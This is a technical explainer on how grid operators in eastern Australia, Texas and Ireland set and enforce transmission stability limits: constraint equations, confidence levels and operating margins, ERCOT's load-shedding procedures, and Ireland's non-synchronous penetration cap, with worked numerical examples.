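The assessment is only as reliable as its models and the limits it tracks, and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal involved a failure that those limits did not cover. In 1996, a simple calculation of line flows would probably have shown that losing Keeler–Allston would overload neighbouring lines. But a stability simulation using the WSCC's standard data would probably have reassured operators, because that model showed the swings dying away even after the loss of Keeler–Allston.

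## Australia: turning thousands of simulations into one limit

In eastern Australia, the stability limit on a major interface is an equation. The limit depends on which plants are running, the demand and the flows elsewhere, and computers recalculate it every five minutes. Engineers fit the equation to simulations of many conditions, then use the scatter of the results to decide how much to subtract from the value it gives. In contrast, the limit on the California–Oregon Intertie in August 1996 was a fixed 4,740 megawatts, and the companies that set it had not studied the conditions that occurred on the day of the blackout.

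The equations apply to the National Electricity Market (NEM), which covers the eastern and southern states. Its network runs for more than 4,000 kilometres, from Cairns to Port Lincoln in South Australia, with a direct-current link to Tasmania. Stephen Boroczky and Lochana Perera, engineers at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), wrote a chapter on the NEM for the 2021 collection edited by Nuthalapati. They describe a long, thin, loosely meshed grid where stability often limits flows before overheating does.

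AEMO operates the grid, but the companies that own the transmission lines calculate most of the stability limits. AEMO's *Limits advice* names two exceptions. The state body VicGrid now calculates the limits for Victoria, and AEMO itself calculates the limits that prevent slow, growing swings, because such swings involve the whole grid.

### From simulated cases to an equation

The limit on flow from Victoria to New South Wales covers four interconnecting lines. The contingency that sets it is usually a short circuit from two phases to ground on the 500-kilovolt line between Hazelwood and South Morang, followed by the loss of that line. This fault is less severe than the three-phase fault that PJM simulates.

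Engineers start by building study cases, each a complete state of the grid. According to AEMO's policy *Confidence Levels, Offsets & Operating Margins* (Blake, 2010), they vary the number of generators running at each power station, the equipment supporting the voltage, the transfers between regions, and demand. In each case they find the highest transfer at which the grid survives the contingency.

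In *Inter-Jurisdictional Review of Limit Advice and Constraint Equation Development and Assessment*, Bryant (2025) describes such a case as being at the edge of stability, where one more megawatt would make it unstable. The review, which the consultancy Ampere Labs wrote for Western Australia's economic regulator, says that a limit can require more than 1,000 cases, so engineers often automate the work. Boroczky and Perera write of thousands of cases.

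The engineers then fit a linear equation to the limits they have found:

L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here L is the limit in megawatts, the x's are the conditions the engineers varied, and the b's are the coefficients that bring the equation closest to the simulated limits. If a case's simulated limit is far from the equation's result, Blake has the engineers check the case for data errors, then consider adding a squared term or a variable they left out. To find a missing variable, they often have to look more closely at how the grid lost stability and simulate more cases.

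Suppose the result for some interface is

L = 1,450 + 50n − 0.25G

where n is the number of generators running at one power station and G is the output of another plant in megawatts. (These numbers are invented, and real equations have more terms.) With four generators running and G at 1,200, the fitted limit is 1,350 megawatts.

### Confidence levels and offsets

An equation that runs through the middle of the cases is too high for about half of them, so the network company lowers it. Most companies do this with a confidence level:

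L₉₅ = L − 1.65s

The standard error s measures the typical gap between a simulated limit and the limit the equation gives. If the gaps follow a bell curve, 95 percent of the simulated limits lie above the lowered equation. With a standard error of 30 megawatts, the limit falls by 49.5 megawatts to 1,300.5 megawatts.

Transgrid, the network company in New South Wales, uses an offset instead. It lowers the equation by the largest gap on the unsafe side, so that no simulated limit is below it. If the errors in 1,000 cases followed a bell curve with the same standard error, the worst case would typically be about 97 megawatts below the equation. The limit would then be 1,253 megawatts, 48 lower than with the confidence level. An offset covers every studied case, but a single odd case can lower the limit under all conditions, including those in which the equation was accurate.

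### The operating margin

The limit now allows for errors in the fit. AEMO still has to allow for what happens when it uses the limit, and it does so with the operating margin, which Blake first defines as

operating margin = modelling approximation + dispatch error + measurement error

The policy then drops the first term, on the grounds that engineers already choose cautious assumptions wherever a model is uncertain. In practice the formula is

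operating margin = dispatch error + measurement error

Dropping the term for modelling errors is safe only if the assumptions really are cautious. In 1996, the western American utilities' standard models unintentionally overstated damping. Later descriptions of the Australian margin, by Boroczky and Perera and by Bryant, again include modelling errors among the things it covers, although the 2010 formula adds no megawatts for them.

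Dispatch error arises because the dispatch software sets targets for the end of each five-minute interval and treats other flows, outputs and loads as constant until then. Generators also miss their targets, or move away from them to help control the frequency. AEMO estimates the error by comparing actual flows with targets during past periods when an interconnector was at its limit. It sets this part of the margin so that the flow exceeds the limit for no more than an agreed percentage of that time, and can increase it if the largest excess is too big. Blake considers it neither practicable nor efficient to rule out every excess.

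For measurement error, AEMO compares the metered flows with the state estimator's figures and again sets an allowance large enough to cover the error all but an agreed percentage of the time. An interconnector can consist of several lines, so the comparison uses their total flow.

If dispatch error needs 25 megawatts and measurement error 15, the whole calculation looks like this:

| Step | Megawatts |
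|---|---|
| Fitted limit | 1,350 |
| Confidence level, 1.65 × 30 | −49.5 |
| Operating margin, 25 + 15 | −40 |
| Operating limit | 1,260.5 |

The two buffers add up to 89.5 megawatts. If they covered independent random errors, an engineer could combine them as √(49.5² + 40²) = 63.6 megawatts, because both errors would rarely be at their worst together. The operating limit would then be about 1,286 megawatts, about 26 megawatts higher than with plain addition.

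AEMO adds the buffers anyway because engineers chose the cases rather than drawing them at random, so the scatter around the fitted equation is not a true statistical distribution of how the grid operates. The equation's error also persists, while dispatch errors change from one interval to the next. If the equation is 60 megawatts too high for the present combination of plants, it stays too high for as long as that combination lasts, and the flow will also overshoot its target in many intervals during that time.

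### What the 95 percent refers to

The percentage in a 95 percent confidence level is a share of the cases that engineers simulated. Blake warns against reading it as a 95 percent chance that the grid is within its true limit, because the study cases are "not statistically related to actual operating conditions".

An equation set at a 95 percent confidence level would give a limit above the true one in 50 of 1,000 cases. Suppose a particular power station was shut down in all 50. With the confidence level still at 95 percent, the equation could be too high for an entire month if the station closed for maintenance, but might never be too high in a year when the station stayed open.

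The danger is also greatest when the limit binds, meaning the dispatch software has pushed the flow up to it. At low flows, an equation that is 60 megawatts too high does no harm. To estimate the chance of being safe when the limit binds, engineers would need to know how often each combination of conditions occurs at those times. A set of cases chosen to cover the possibilities doesn't contain that information.

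The 40-megawatt operating margin adds some protection for these cases. If the scatter is bell-shaped, only one or two of the 1,000 simulated limits would be below the final 1,260 megawatts. But the margin is meant to cover errors in the flow and the meters, so it provides this extra protection only when those errors are small.

The remaining 5 percent is also not the chance of a blackout, because even when the flow is above its true limit, the grid loses synchronism only if the fault occurs. Blake considers a sufficiently severe fault at the critical place during maximum transfer unlikely, though much more likely when there is lightning nearby. The policy is still cautious about transient stability because losing synchronism could shut down part or all of the grid.

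### The constraint in the five-minute dispatch

AEMO checks the network company's equation and rewrites it as a constraint for its dispatch software, which calculates every five minutes the cheapest way to meet demand. According to AEMO's *Constraint Frequently Asked Questions*, the left side contains whatever the software can control, such as plant outputs and interconnector flows. Everything else, including the confidence level and the operating margin, goes on the right and reaches the software as a single number.

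In the example, the software controls the flow F and the plant output G, so G has to move to the left:

F + 0.25G ≤ 1,450 + 50n − 49.5 − 40

With four generators running, the right side is 1,560.5, but the limit on the flow is still 1,260.5 when G is 1,200. The software can now change the flow and G together. If it lowers G by 100 megawatts, it can schedule 25 more on the interface. Bryant reports that AEMO moves a plant to the left side in this way when the plant's coefficient is larger than 0.07. Plants with smaller coefficients stay on the right, because changing their output would do little to relieve the limit.

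When the constraint binds, the software also calculates its marginal value, which is how much the cost of dispatch would change if the right side were one megawatt higher. Suppose another megawatt-hour costs $40 in the exporting region and $100 in the importing region. Raising the limit by one megawatt would then save $60 an hour, and the 26 megawatts lost by adding the buffers would cost about $1,550 for every hour that the constraint binds.

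Sometimes the software can't satisfy all the constraints at once. Each constraint has a penalty for breaking it, and the software breaks those with the lowest penalties first. AEMO treats a broken constraint as a sign that the grid may be insecure. When constraints aren't enough, AEMO's *Power System Security Guidelines* (2024) suggest an order for what operators should try. Operators can ask the network company for revised ratings or limits, carry out an agreed plan, rearrange the network, call on reserves, or give plants direct instructions, with cutting off customers as the last resort.

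AEMO's *Limits Advice Guidelines* (2025) ask network companies for a new equation six weeks before new equipment goes live, so that AEMO has time to check the limit and then build and test the constraint. For an outage at short notice, AEMO needs at least four business days and may have to postpone the outage if it gets less. AEMO does not accept graphs or tables, because the software can only use equations.

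### Simulation as a check on the equation

PJM's dispatchers can replace an offline limit with one from a simulation of the grid's current state. In Australia, the equation remains the limit, and AEMO uses simulation mainly to check it. Much like PJM's software, AEMO's DSA software simulates snapshots of the grid, about every ten minutes according to Blake's policy. The policy also says that DSA can show operators whether the grid has exceeded its transient stability limit, but not how far away the limit is.

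That second statement is out of date. By 2021, according to Boroczky and Perera, DSA was calculating the limit itself and showing operators how far the system was from it and which contingency set it. DSA still relies on pass-or-fail simulations, but it now runs a series of them at different transfers, each time halving the range in which the limit could be. It classes a simulation as unstable if any two generators' swings from their starting angles differ by more than a threshold.

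At that time DSA covered six interface scenarios with more than 60 contingencies, and a separate program covered 25 scenarios for voltage collapse. If the present state is unstable, DSA tests lower flows to find how much the flow must fall. The operators then add a temporary constraint so that the normal dispatch process reduces the flow.

DSA can therefore tighten a limit quickly, but a favourable result doesn't loosen one. Under the 2024 guidelines, AEMO keeps to the limit that the network company has signed off. It may use a stricter limit on the company's advice, but a looser one needs a check by AEMO and signatures from both AEMO and the company. In that check, AEMO assesses whether the company's advice is reasonable but does not recalculate the limit.

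AEMO's engineers investigate any DSA alarm they can't explain, and every month they study the constraints that have bound. They also collect statistics on the gap between the real-time limits and the offline ones. If an offline limit is usually well below the real-time one, they study it further and suggest that the network company revise it.

The equation is useful even though AEMO could in principle dispatch the grid directly from DSA's results, because the market also needs limits for future times. AEMO publishes forecasts of prices, outputs and congestion up to seven days ahead. DSA has no snapshots of the future grid to simulate, whereas the equation needs only estimates of its inputs. The dispatch software can also use the equation to calculate how the limit changes with each plant's output, which it could not do with a single number from DSA.

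Like PJM's comparisons, the check can't expose a faulty plant model that both sides share, and the equations and DSA also depend on the same commercial simulation program, PSS/E. But DSA is good at finding combinations of conditions that the equation fits badly.

DSA also has difficulty modelling wind and solar plants. When the software scales up a wind farm's output to test a higher transfer, the wind speed in the model may no longer match that output, and the simulation can fail to start. The models also leave out the fast control loops that let converters follow the grid's voltage, which matter most where the grid is weak. AEMO studies those areas offline with far more detailed simulations, because running them in real time would take too much computing power.

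### Why thermal limits can start with small buffers

A thermal limit prevents a line or transformer from overheating. Bryant gives the constraint for a line that would have to carry extra power if another line tripped:

a₁ΔF₁ + … + aₙΔFₙ ≤ rating − flow − RDF × tripped flow − operating margin

Each ΔF is the change in one plant's output, each a is the share of that change that flows onto the line, and RDF is the share of the other line's flow that would move onto this one if the other line tripped. Suppose the line is rated at 500 megawatts and carries 300, while the other line carries 250, of which 60 percent would move. After the trip, the line would carry 450 megawatts. An operating margin of 10 megawatts leaves 40, so a plant with an a of 0.5 could produce 80 megawatts more.

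The right side uses measured flows, so every dispatch interval starts from what the line is carrying. A separate program calculates what each line would carry after each contingency and how far that is from its rating. When the constraint binds too early or too late, AEMO can see the error in megawatts. It can therefore give a new thermal constraint a small operating margin, or none, and adjust the margin with experience.

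Operators also tend to have more time to correct a mistake. Many lines have a short-term rating that allows a higher flow after a contingency, normally for at least 15 minutes, which gives operators time to reduce the flow. AEMO is stricter about constraints on the flow before any contingency, because a mistake there would overload the line continuously. Serious overloads can still start fires or make other lines trip.

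Nobody can observe a transient stability limit in this way without losing the grid. When AEMO wrote the policy, it had no number to compare with the equation. DSA now provides one by calculating the distance to the limit, but that number comes from a simulation of the generators' motion and depends on many more assumptions than a line flow does, so it gives less reason to start with a small buffer.

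### South Australia, 28 September 2016

None of the method's buffers would have prevented the most serious failure in Boroczky and Perera's chapter. On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, a storm with high winds and lightning caused a series of faults on South Australia's transmission lines and disabled several of them. The voltage dipped six times in 88 seconds. AEMO did not know that the state's wind farms had a protective feature that cut their output after more than a set number of dips within two minutes. The wind farms reduced their output by about 456 megawatts.

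The missing power came instead from Victoria, over the Heywood interconnector. The generators in the two states moved apart in angle until protection detected a loss of synchronism and opened both circuits, and South Australia lost about another 900 megawatts. Its frequency then fell too fast for the automatic scheme that cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, and the whole state lost power. The two generators that were supposed to restart the system both failed to do so, and operators had to restore the state from Victoria. By midnight, 80 to 90 percent of the supply was back.

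The limit equations protect against single contingencies that AEMO considers credible, so they did not cover a rapid series of line faults. Simulating that series would not have been enough unless the models had included the wind farms' protection. The Virginia data centres that disconnected in 2026 posed a similar problem because they also responded to repeated voltage dips.

A confidence level does not protect against this kind of error, because it depends on how much the simulated limits differ from the equation. If every simulation leaves out the same feature, the results can agree closely and still all be too high, while the standard error and the buffer stay small. For comparison, the buffers in the worked example came to 90 megawatts, a fifth of what the wind farms withdrew.

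AEMO therefore responded mainly by changing its models and its list of contingencies. It concluded that models should include all critical protection settings and that studies should consider severe weather with several faults. It also required a minimum number of synchronous generators to run in South Australia. Under the 2024 guidelines, operators can temporarily treat an unlikely event as credible when lightning, severe wind, bushfire or another threat makes it more likely.

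A limit can fall a long way when the operator judges that two circuits could plausibly fail together. In August 2018, a lightning strike on one tower disconnected both circuits between Queensland and New South Wales. AEMO now limits the southward flow to 850 megawatts whenever it judges the loss of both circuits to be credible.

### Who questions a limit that is too low

Blake's policy carries a later date, but its text goes back to 2007, and later versions only changed the branding and added a disclaimer. Bryant's review of July 2025 still listed it among AEMO's current procedures, and AEMO's guidelines of February 2025 still refer network companies to it. AEMO has updated related documents, including its guidelines for stability studies, which its *2025 Power System Stability Guidelines Consultation* (2026) amended from 12 January 2026.

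Bryant compared Australia's main market with those of Ireland, California, Texas and New Zealand. None of the five requires an outside body to oversee how limits and constraint equations are made. Western Australia, which has a separate grid, is unusual in giving that task to its regulator. Elsewhere, outsiders often monitor grid reliability, but there is little scrutiny of whether limits are lower than necessary. After a blackout in the Pacific Southwest in 2011, California's grid operator agreed to pay a $6 million penalty over a risk it had missed. Bryant found no comparable pressure on operators to avoid setting limits too low.

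In the NEM, AEMO can remove a thermal constraint from the dispatch if it proves too conservative, but its policy is never to remove a stability constraint. Bryant suggests that this is because the control room has few tools for watching stability in real time and so depends on the equations. That is plausible for limits outside DSA's scenarios, but less so for the main interconnectors, where the software has been calculating its own limit since at least 2021. A better explanation may be that setting a limit 50 megawatts too low makes electricity somewhat more expensive, while setting it 50 megawatts too high could contribute to a blackout.

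Under AEMO's 2025 guidelines, limits that restrict flows too much should trigger a review, and market participants can report a constraint that seems wrong. AEMO publishes the constraints and their marginal values, so a generator can see what a limit costs. But network companies generally don't publish the studies behind their equations, so outsiders can't tell how much of a restriction is necessary.

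## Texas: what operators do as a flow nears its limit

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for more than 27 million customers. While AEMO's dispatch software calculates stability limits from equations, ERCOT still takes about half of its limits from tables that list them by outage. ERCOT publishes its control-room procedures, which set out what operators should do at each stage as a flow approaches its limit, from adjusting the dispatch to cutting off customers.

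### Why long lines reach stability limits first

ERCOT uses a Generic Transmission Constraint, or GTC, to manage each interface that has a stability limit. The grid's wind and solar plants are mostly in West Texas, the Panhandle and coastal areas, and much of their power travels a long way to cities. *Online Stability Assessment at ERCOT* (Madam, 2025) reports that the grid had about 39,500 megawatts of wind capacity and 30,300 megawatts of solar in 2025. On 1 March that year, wind and solar supplied about 76 percent of demand, a preliminary record.

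A line's thermal rating depends on how hot its conductors get, which has little to do with length. But the most power a line can transfer falls as the line gets longer. Ignoring losses, it is

Pmax = V²/X

where V is the voltage and X is the line's reactance, a form of opposition to alternating current that grows with length. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line has a reactance of 0.35 ohms per kilometre and can carry 1,500 megawatts without overheating. If it is 100 kilometres long, Pmax is 3,400 megawatts and heat sets the limit. At 400 kilometres, Pmax is only 850 megawatts, so the line reaches its maximum transfer while the conductors are still well below their rated temperature. The stability limit is lower still, because the grid must also survive a fault.

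The same lines also have voltage problems. A line consumes reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its current, so doubling the flow roughly quadruples the voltage support it needs. *Use of Generic Transmission Constraints in ERCOT* (ERCOT, 2020) also lists generators that lose synchronism after a nearby fault and groups of generators that swing against each other. Most inverter-based resources also need a strong grid to work properly. When West Texas is windy and sunny, few or no synchronous generators may be running there, and the inverters' controls can start to oscillate or disconnect the plants. All these problems get worse on long, heavily loaded paths, so fixing only one may not raise the limit much.

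Texas had 4 GTCs in 2014 and 15 in 2020, according to Gnanam's *Practices and Challenges To Manage Transmission Constraints* (2021). The procedures in force in mid-2026 covered 23 interfaces, a few of which consisted of two separately monitored constraints.

### How ERCOT fills and reads its tables

Before a new plant connects, the local transmission company studies its effect on stability. Every three months, ERCOT also studies, as a group, all the plants due to start up in a coming quarter. If the studies reveal an instability that lower plant output would prevent, engineers choose the lines that make up the interface and calculate its limits, first with every line in service and then with particular lines out. Gnanam described the conditions they assumed as a conservative, worst-case snapshot of a stressed grid.

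A table might set no limit with every line in service, 900 megawatts with line A out, and 650 with line B out (these numbers are invented). ERCOT notes for many of its interfaces that no local voltage problem exists until a line is out. Madam explains that software finds the limit that applies by comparing the equipment status reported from substations with the table. When a listed line goes out, operators also look up the limit and update the display that tracks flows against limits.

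No table can cover every combination of outages, since just 20 lines can produce 20 single outages, 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three. When the West Texas export interface has a combination of outages that the table doesn't cover, engineers study the new network by hand and may set a lower limit. This practice partly serves the purpose of NERC's old rule on unknown operating states.

An outage can also change which plants send power through which lines, so limiting the interface no longer restrains the right plants. ERCOT could in principle define a separate GTC for each combination of outages, but in 2020 its systems couldn't handle definitions that changed with outages. Adding even an ordinary GTC to the network model took three to four weeks, and updating the control-room displays took about a week more. But if an unexpected instability appears in real time, ERCOT can create a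 GTC immediately and notify the market.

Some long lines in Texas have series capacitors, which cancel part of the reactance and let the lines carry more power. After certain outages, these capacitors can exchange energy with a nearby plant at a frequency below 60 Hz, and the resulting resonance can damage equipment. ERCOT measures how close a plant is to this condition in outages rather than megawatts. Its software warns operators when a plant is three outages away and raises an alarm at two. A plant can stay in the alarm state for up to eight hours. Operators bypass the capacitors or, at some sites, order the plant offline.

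### Holding the flow in dispatch

ERCOT's dispatch software, like AEMO's, runs every five minutes. It uses shift factors, which give the share of a change in each plant's output that flows across the interface. Suppose two wind farms offer power at the same price, one with a shift factor of 80 percent and the other with 40 percent. To take 40 megawatts off the interface, the software could cut the first farm's output by 50 megawatts or the second's by 100, so it cuts the first farm's. ERCOT leaves a constraint out of dispatch if no plant has a shift factor of at least 2 percent, because a plant at that level would have to reduce its output by 50 megawatts to take one megawatt off the interface.

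ERCOT's procedure for ordinary stability limits, which took effect on 1 July, covers 14 interfaces (ERCOT, 2026). As the flow approaches 85 percent of the stability limit, the operator activates a constraint in the dispatch software to hold it to that level. Once the flow steadies, the operator can raise the constraint to as much as 98 percent of the limit. With a stability limit of 1,000 megawatts, the software would first hold the flow to 850 megawatts and later allow up to 980.

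In effect, the operating margin shrinks from 15 percent to 2 percent as the operator sees how well the plants are following their instructions. AEMO derives its margins from past errors in dispatch and measurement, while ERCOT's procedure uses the same round percentages for all 14 interfaces. When a contingency could overload a single line, operators normally wait to act until the predicted flow nears 98 percent of the line's emergency rating. They may tighten that constraint, but not below 95 percent.

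Sometimes dispatch can't bring a flow down. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026), in force since 1 September, covers this situation for congestion in general. Operators check that the measured flow agrees with the state estimator and that the contingency makes sense for the present grid. If the problem is real, they have several options:

- They make sure that plants are following their dispatch instructions.
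- They release capacity that plants are holding as reserve, or start more plants.
- They use equipment that supports the voltage.
- They override a plant's dispatch limits by hand and announce the action on ERCOT's website.

If these measures fail and the grid is in an unreliable state, operators issue an Emergency Notice. As a last resort, they can order load shedding, cutting off power to some customers. ERCOT numbers the steps in its procedures only for reference, so operators can reorder or skip them.

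### Limits that could bring down more than one area

The other nine interfaces have Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits (IROLs), whose breach could affect the wider grid. When deciding if a limit is an IROL, ERCOT considers whether the studied event would cause the loss of more than 2,000 megawatts of load. Operators keep a wider margin on these interfaces, holding the flow to no more than 90 or 93 percent of the limit, depending on the interface, under a procedure that took effect on 1 May (ERCOT, 2026).

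The steps beyond that depend on whether the problem is too much power leaving an area or too much entering it:

| Flow, as a share of the limit | Exports from West Texas | Imports to Far West Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Activate the constraint at 85%, then hold the flow at up to 93% | Activate the constraint at 85%, then hold the flow at up to 90% |
| 90% | | Issue a Watch, use reserves and ask large sites to reduce consumption |
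| Near 95% | Tighten the constraint to at least 85%, rerun dispatch and order plants to follow their targets | Issue an Emergency Notice and call on customers who have contracts to reduce demand |
| 95% or above | Order the wind and solar plants furthest from their targets to go to zero at once | |
| Near 97% | Confirm that transmission companies can open these plants' breakers remotely | |
| Near 99% | Have the transmission companies open the breakers | |
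| Near 100% | | Cut off other customers |

The steps for exports from the Panhandle and the McCamey area are nearly identical to those for West Texas. An order to cut output to zero overrides the normal limit on how fast a plant may change its output. ERCOT starts with the plants furthest from their targets because dispatch has already failed to control them.

Far West Texas can have more power than it can send out on a windy afternoon. It can also have trouble importing power on a calm evening, when its own wind and solar output is low and there may be too little voltage support for the imports.

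South Texas exports are an exception to the usual remedy. If operators still can't keep the flow below 100 percent of its limit after reducing plant output, they also cut off customers under ERCOT's load-shedding table. This is probably because the rest of Texas may have no spare generation to replace the lost power.

For imports to Houston, ERCOT tracks the megawatts left before the voltage stability limit:

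| Megawatts left | Operator's action |
|---|---|
| 500 | Have transmission companies switch equipment to raise the voltage |
| 400 | Activate the relevant constraints in dispatch |
| 300 | Use slower reserves and issue a Watch |
| 200 | Order quick-start plants in the area to run |
| 100 | Call on customers who have contracts to reduce demand, and issue an Emergency Notice |
| Below 25 | Cut off other customers in blocks of 100 megawatts |

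Unlike a margin fixed in megawatts, a percentage margin shrinks when the limit falls. Holding the flow to 93 percent of a 5,000-megawatt limit leaves a margin of 350 megawatts. If an outage lowers the limit to 2,000 megawatts, the same percentage leaves only 140, although the largest plant that might trip is no smaller.

Operators also watch for dangerous overloads that no stability table covers. If one outage would push another line to 125 percent of its emergency rating, an engineer removes the failed equipment and the overloaded line from a model of the grid and recalculates the flows. If further lines exceed 125 percent, the engineer removes those too, for up to five rounds. ERCOT treats the case as a potential cascade if overloads continue or the calculation finds no solution. The test calculates only steady flows, so it can't detect growing swings like those of August 1996.

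### Cutting off customers before the limit

A flow may exceed an IROL for at most 30 minutes, or less if the risk becomes unacceptable sooner, according to the definition reproduced on ps-wiki. During that time, the grid may be unable to survive the listed fault.

ERCOT's January 2026 procedure for shift supervisors is stricter than the definition, which allows a short exceedance. ERCOT (2026) states that the flow "MUST NOT be allowed to exceed its limit" and calls any exceedance a violation of NERC's standards. If the flow does exceed the limit, the supervisor notifies the control-room director immediately and records the conditions that caused it. An engineer saves a snapshot of the grid from near the worst moment.

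When a flow is rising gradually, operators can order plants offline or cut off customers before it reaches the limit. They can't prevent a breach when a line trip suddenly lowers the limit. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* lets the operator on duty shed load immediately, without approval from senior staff. Bonneville's dispatcher had no comparable authority over the dam at The Dalles in August 1996.

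Cutting off customers does certain harm, so it is justified only if the blackout it might prevent is large and likely enough. Suppose operators cut 100 megawatts for an hour to avoid losing 2,000 megawatts for an hour if a line fault occurs. By a rough calculation that counts only lost energy, this is worthwhile if the chance of the fault during that hour is above 5 percent, which would be very high for one particular line in ordinary weather.

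If the fault would instead black out the whole grid at its record demand of 85,508 megawatts, the break-even chance falls to about 0.12 percent. If that blackout lasted 24 hours, the break-even chance would be about 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000. Under ERCOT's procedures, operators don't have to make this calculation during an emergency, when they would have little basis for estimating the probability. ERCOT's case for shedding load early therefore depends mostly on the possibility of a very large or long blackout.

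### Calculating limits every ten minutes

ERCOT has calculated voltage stability limits online since 2004. In November 2024 it added a transient stability tool that, much like PJM's, simulates contingencies on the present grid. Both tools run every ten minutes, using the state estimator's latest results.

ERCOT is moving to online stability tools mainly because fixed studies increasingly cannot represent the variety of conditions on its grid. As at PJM, an online tool also removes the need for a manual study after several unexpected outages. Madam adds that ERCOT can use the tools to compare simulations with real events. ERCOT can also assess stability a day ahead, using forecasts of demand, wind and solar, and then postpone an outage or start another plant to make more transmission capacity available.

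The transient tool took longer than planned. In October 2021 Gnanam expected it in 2022, but it still lacked models for about 34.5 percent of the inverter-based resources. Many manufacturers had supplied models in their own code for PSS/E, which ERCOT uses offline. Generic substitutes were unsuitable where the grid is weak, which is where accurate inverter models matter most.

Madam said in March 2025 that the new tool contained dynamic models for all inverter-based resources, but listed missing models in some GTC areas as an obstacle to adding more constraints. Engineers have to set up scenarios for these areas and adjust them until the results look right. ERCOT also updates its network model every week, so the dynamic models and scenarios need constant maintenance. Each new GTC adds more simulations to the ten-minute cycle.

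By mid-2026 the transient tool was the primary source of limits for only four of the 14 ordinary interfaces. For a fifth, East Texas, operators used the lower of the transient and voltage results. The other nine still relied on tables from offline studies. None of the procedures for the nine IROLs, which cover the interfaces where a mistake could do the most damage, used the transient tool to set a limit. Six used the online voltage tool, two used tables, and the Panhandle procedure used whichever of the two gave the lower limit.

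### When the tool fails or disagrees with the table

If an online tool has not run for 15 to 20 minutes, operators restart the chain of calculations and call a support engineer. After 30 minutes without a solution, they issue an Advisory to the transmission companies and the companies that schedule power plants. If a major line or plant goes out in the meantime, they ask the engineer to check the limits with a manual study.

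If the transient tool fails, operators keep the last good limit for the four interfaces that depend on it until the tool recovers or the network changes. If the network changes, they check whether the table lists the outage and use the table's limit if it is lower. This is close to PJM's practice, but ERCOT's last good limit can stay in use after an outage if the table doesn't list that outage or gives a higher limit. Operators might then be relying on a limit calculated for the network before the outage until the engineer finishes the manual study.

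A working tool can also give a limit far from the table's. A higher online limit may be correct because the table is based on worse conditions, and a lower one may be correct if, for instance, poor coordination between plants and transmission companies leaves voltages weaker than in the offline study. ERCOT's *W-A010225-01 Update Generic Limits identification process for Real Time Operations* (2026) requires operators, from 7 January, to use the lower limit when both online tools apply, or when the voltage tool and an offline dynamic study apply.

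Taking the lower limit protects against an error that makes one method too optimistic. But the rule doesn't settle disagreements on the four interfaces where the transient tool comes first, so an online limit well above the table's can remain in use there as long as the tool is running. Neither the January notice nor the July procedure specifies how large a gap should make operators question the result, so they must rely on their own judgement and the support engineer's.

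### What conservative limits cost

Madam reported in 2025 that the major GTCs were among the ten most congested constraints on ERCOT's grid, and that keeping within them required high curtailment of wind and solar plants. The presentation didn't give a total for the curtailed energy or its cost. Wind and solar plants have no fuel costs, so replacing each megawatt-hour that ERCOT curtails usually means paying for fuel at another plant.

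Suppose the true stability limit of an export interface is 5,000 megawatts, but the table lists 4,500 because it uses worst-case assumptions. If operators hold the flow to 93 percent of the listed limit, they allow 4,185 megawatts. With an accurate online limit and the same percentage margin, they would allow 4,650, or 465 megawatts more. If the extra wind power replaced generation costing $30 per megawatt-hour, it would save about $14,000 for every hour the constraint was binding. Raising the 93 percent to 98 percent without correcting the table would gain only 225 megawatts and would use up part of the buffer against sudden changes in flow.

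New lines could remove some of these limits. Within 180 days of a GTC's start, ERCOT has to publish options for ending it, most of which require major transmission upgrades. But if redispatch can keep the flow within a stability limit, ERCOT doesn't count the constraint as a reliability violation. It then recommends an upgrade only if the yearly savings in production costs at least equal the project's yearly cost. If a table limit is too low, the estimated savings are too high, because a more accurate limit would remove some of the curtailment without the upgrade.

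Even a worthwhile transmission line takes three to six years to build, while new power plants take six months to two years. Wind and solar capacity can therefore keep growing behind a constrained interface while the line is being built, and operators have to curtail more of their output.

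## Ireland: raising a limit step by step

The best-known stability limit on the island of Ireland allows wind, solar and imports to supply at most about 75 percent of the whole island's power at any moment. EirGrid runs the grid in the Republic and SONI runs the one in Northern Ireland, but all the synchronous generators on the island turn in step as one system. The limit started at 50 percent, and the two operators raised it five points at a time. They also limit individual flows, as Texas does with separate stability limits for 23 interfaces.

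### One percentage for several risks

The operators call this percentage system non-synchronous penetration, or SNSP. EirGrid and SONI's *Operational Policy Roadmap 2025-2035* (2025) gives the formula:

SNSP = 100 × (non-synchronous generation + net imports) / (demand + net exports)

Imports count as non-synchronous because they arrive from Great Britain over direct-current cables, which carry power without keeping the generators at the two ends in step. EirGrid and SONI's *System Non-Synchronous Penetration Calculation Update* (2025) revises the definition to also add the power batteries discharge to the top of the fraction and the power they draw to charge to the bottom.

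Suppose customers are using 4,000 megawatts and the cables are exporting 400. The bottom of the fraction is 4,400, so with a 75 percent limit, wind and solar can supply up to 3,300 megawatts, and synchronous plants have to supply the other 1,100. Without the exports, wind and solar could supply only 3,000. If the island were importing 400 megawatts instead, the imports would count toward the limit, leaving 2,600 for wind and solar.

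A small grid needs such a limit sooner than a large one because a single failure removes a larger share of its power. According to EirGrid and SONI's *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride-Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025), the island's demand peaked at 7,502 megawatts in January 2025 and had fallen as low as 3,095 the previous June. One cable to Great Britain can carry about 500 megawatts, a sixth of that minimum. When a cable fails, the frequency starts to change at a rate of

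RoCoF = f × ΔP / 2E

where f is the normal frequency of 50 Hz, ΔP the lost power, and E the energy stored in the rotating machines that remain. If they store 23,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 500 megawatts changes the frequency by 0.54 Hz per second. With half the stored energy, the rate doubles. Most wind and solar plants add nothing to E, so the frequency becomes less steady as they displace synchronous generators.

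*Facilitation of Renewables*, a set of studies from 2010, also found problems with transient stability and voltage after faults. EirGrid and SONI describe SNSP as an approximation that covers all of these problems with one constraint. It works because each problem tends to get worse as fewer synchronous machines run. But the risks at 75 percent SNSP can differ from hour to hour, depending on which machines are running and where. The operators can also add inertia without changing SNSP by running synchronous condensers, which spin in step with the grid but generate no power.

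### From 50 to 75 percent

| Limit | How it came into force |
|---|---|
| 50% | The 2010 studies |
| 55% | Trial from 16 October 2015, permanent from 1 March 2016 |
| 60% and 65% | Both reached by December 2018 |
| 70% | Trial completed in early 2021, with over 250 hours above 65% |
| 75% | 11-month trial with 232 hours above 70%, permanent from April 2022 |
| 80% | Trial planned for 2025, not begun by June 2026 |

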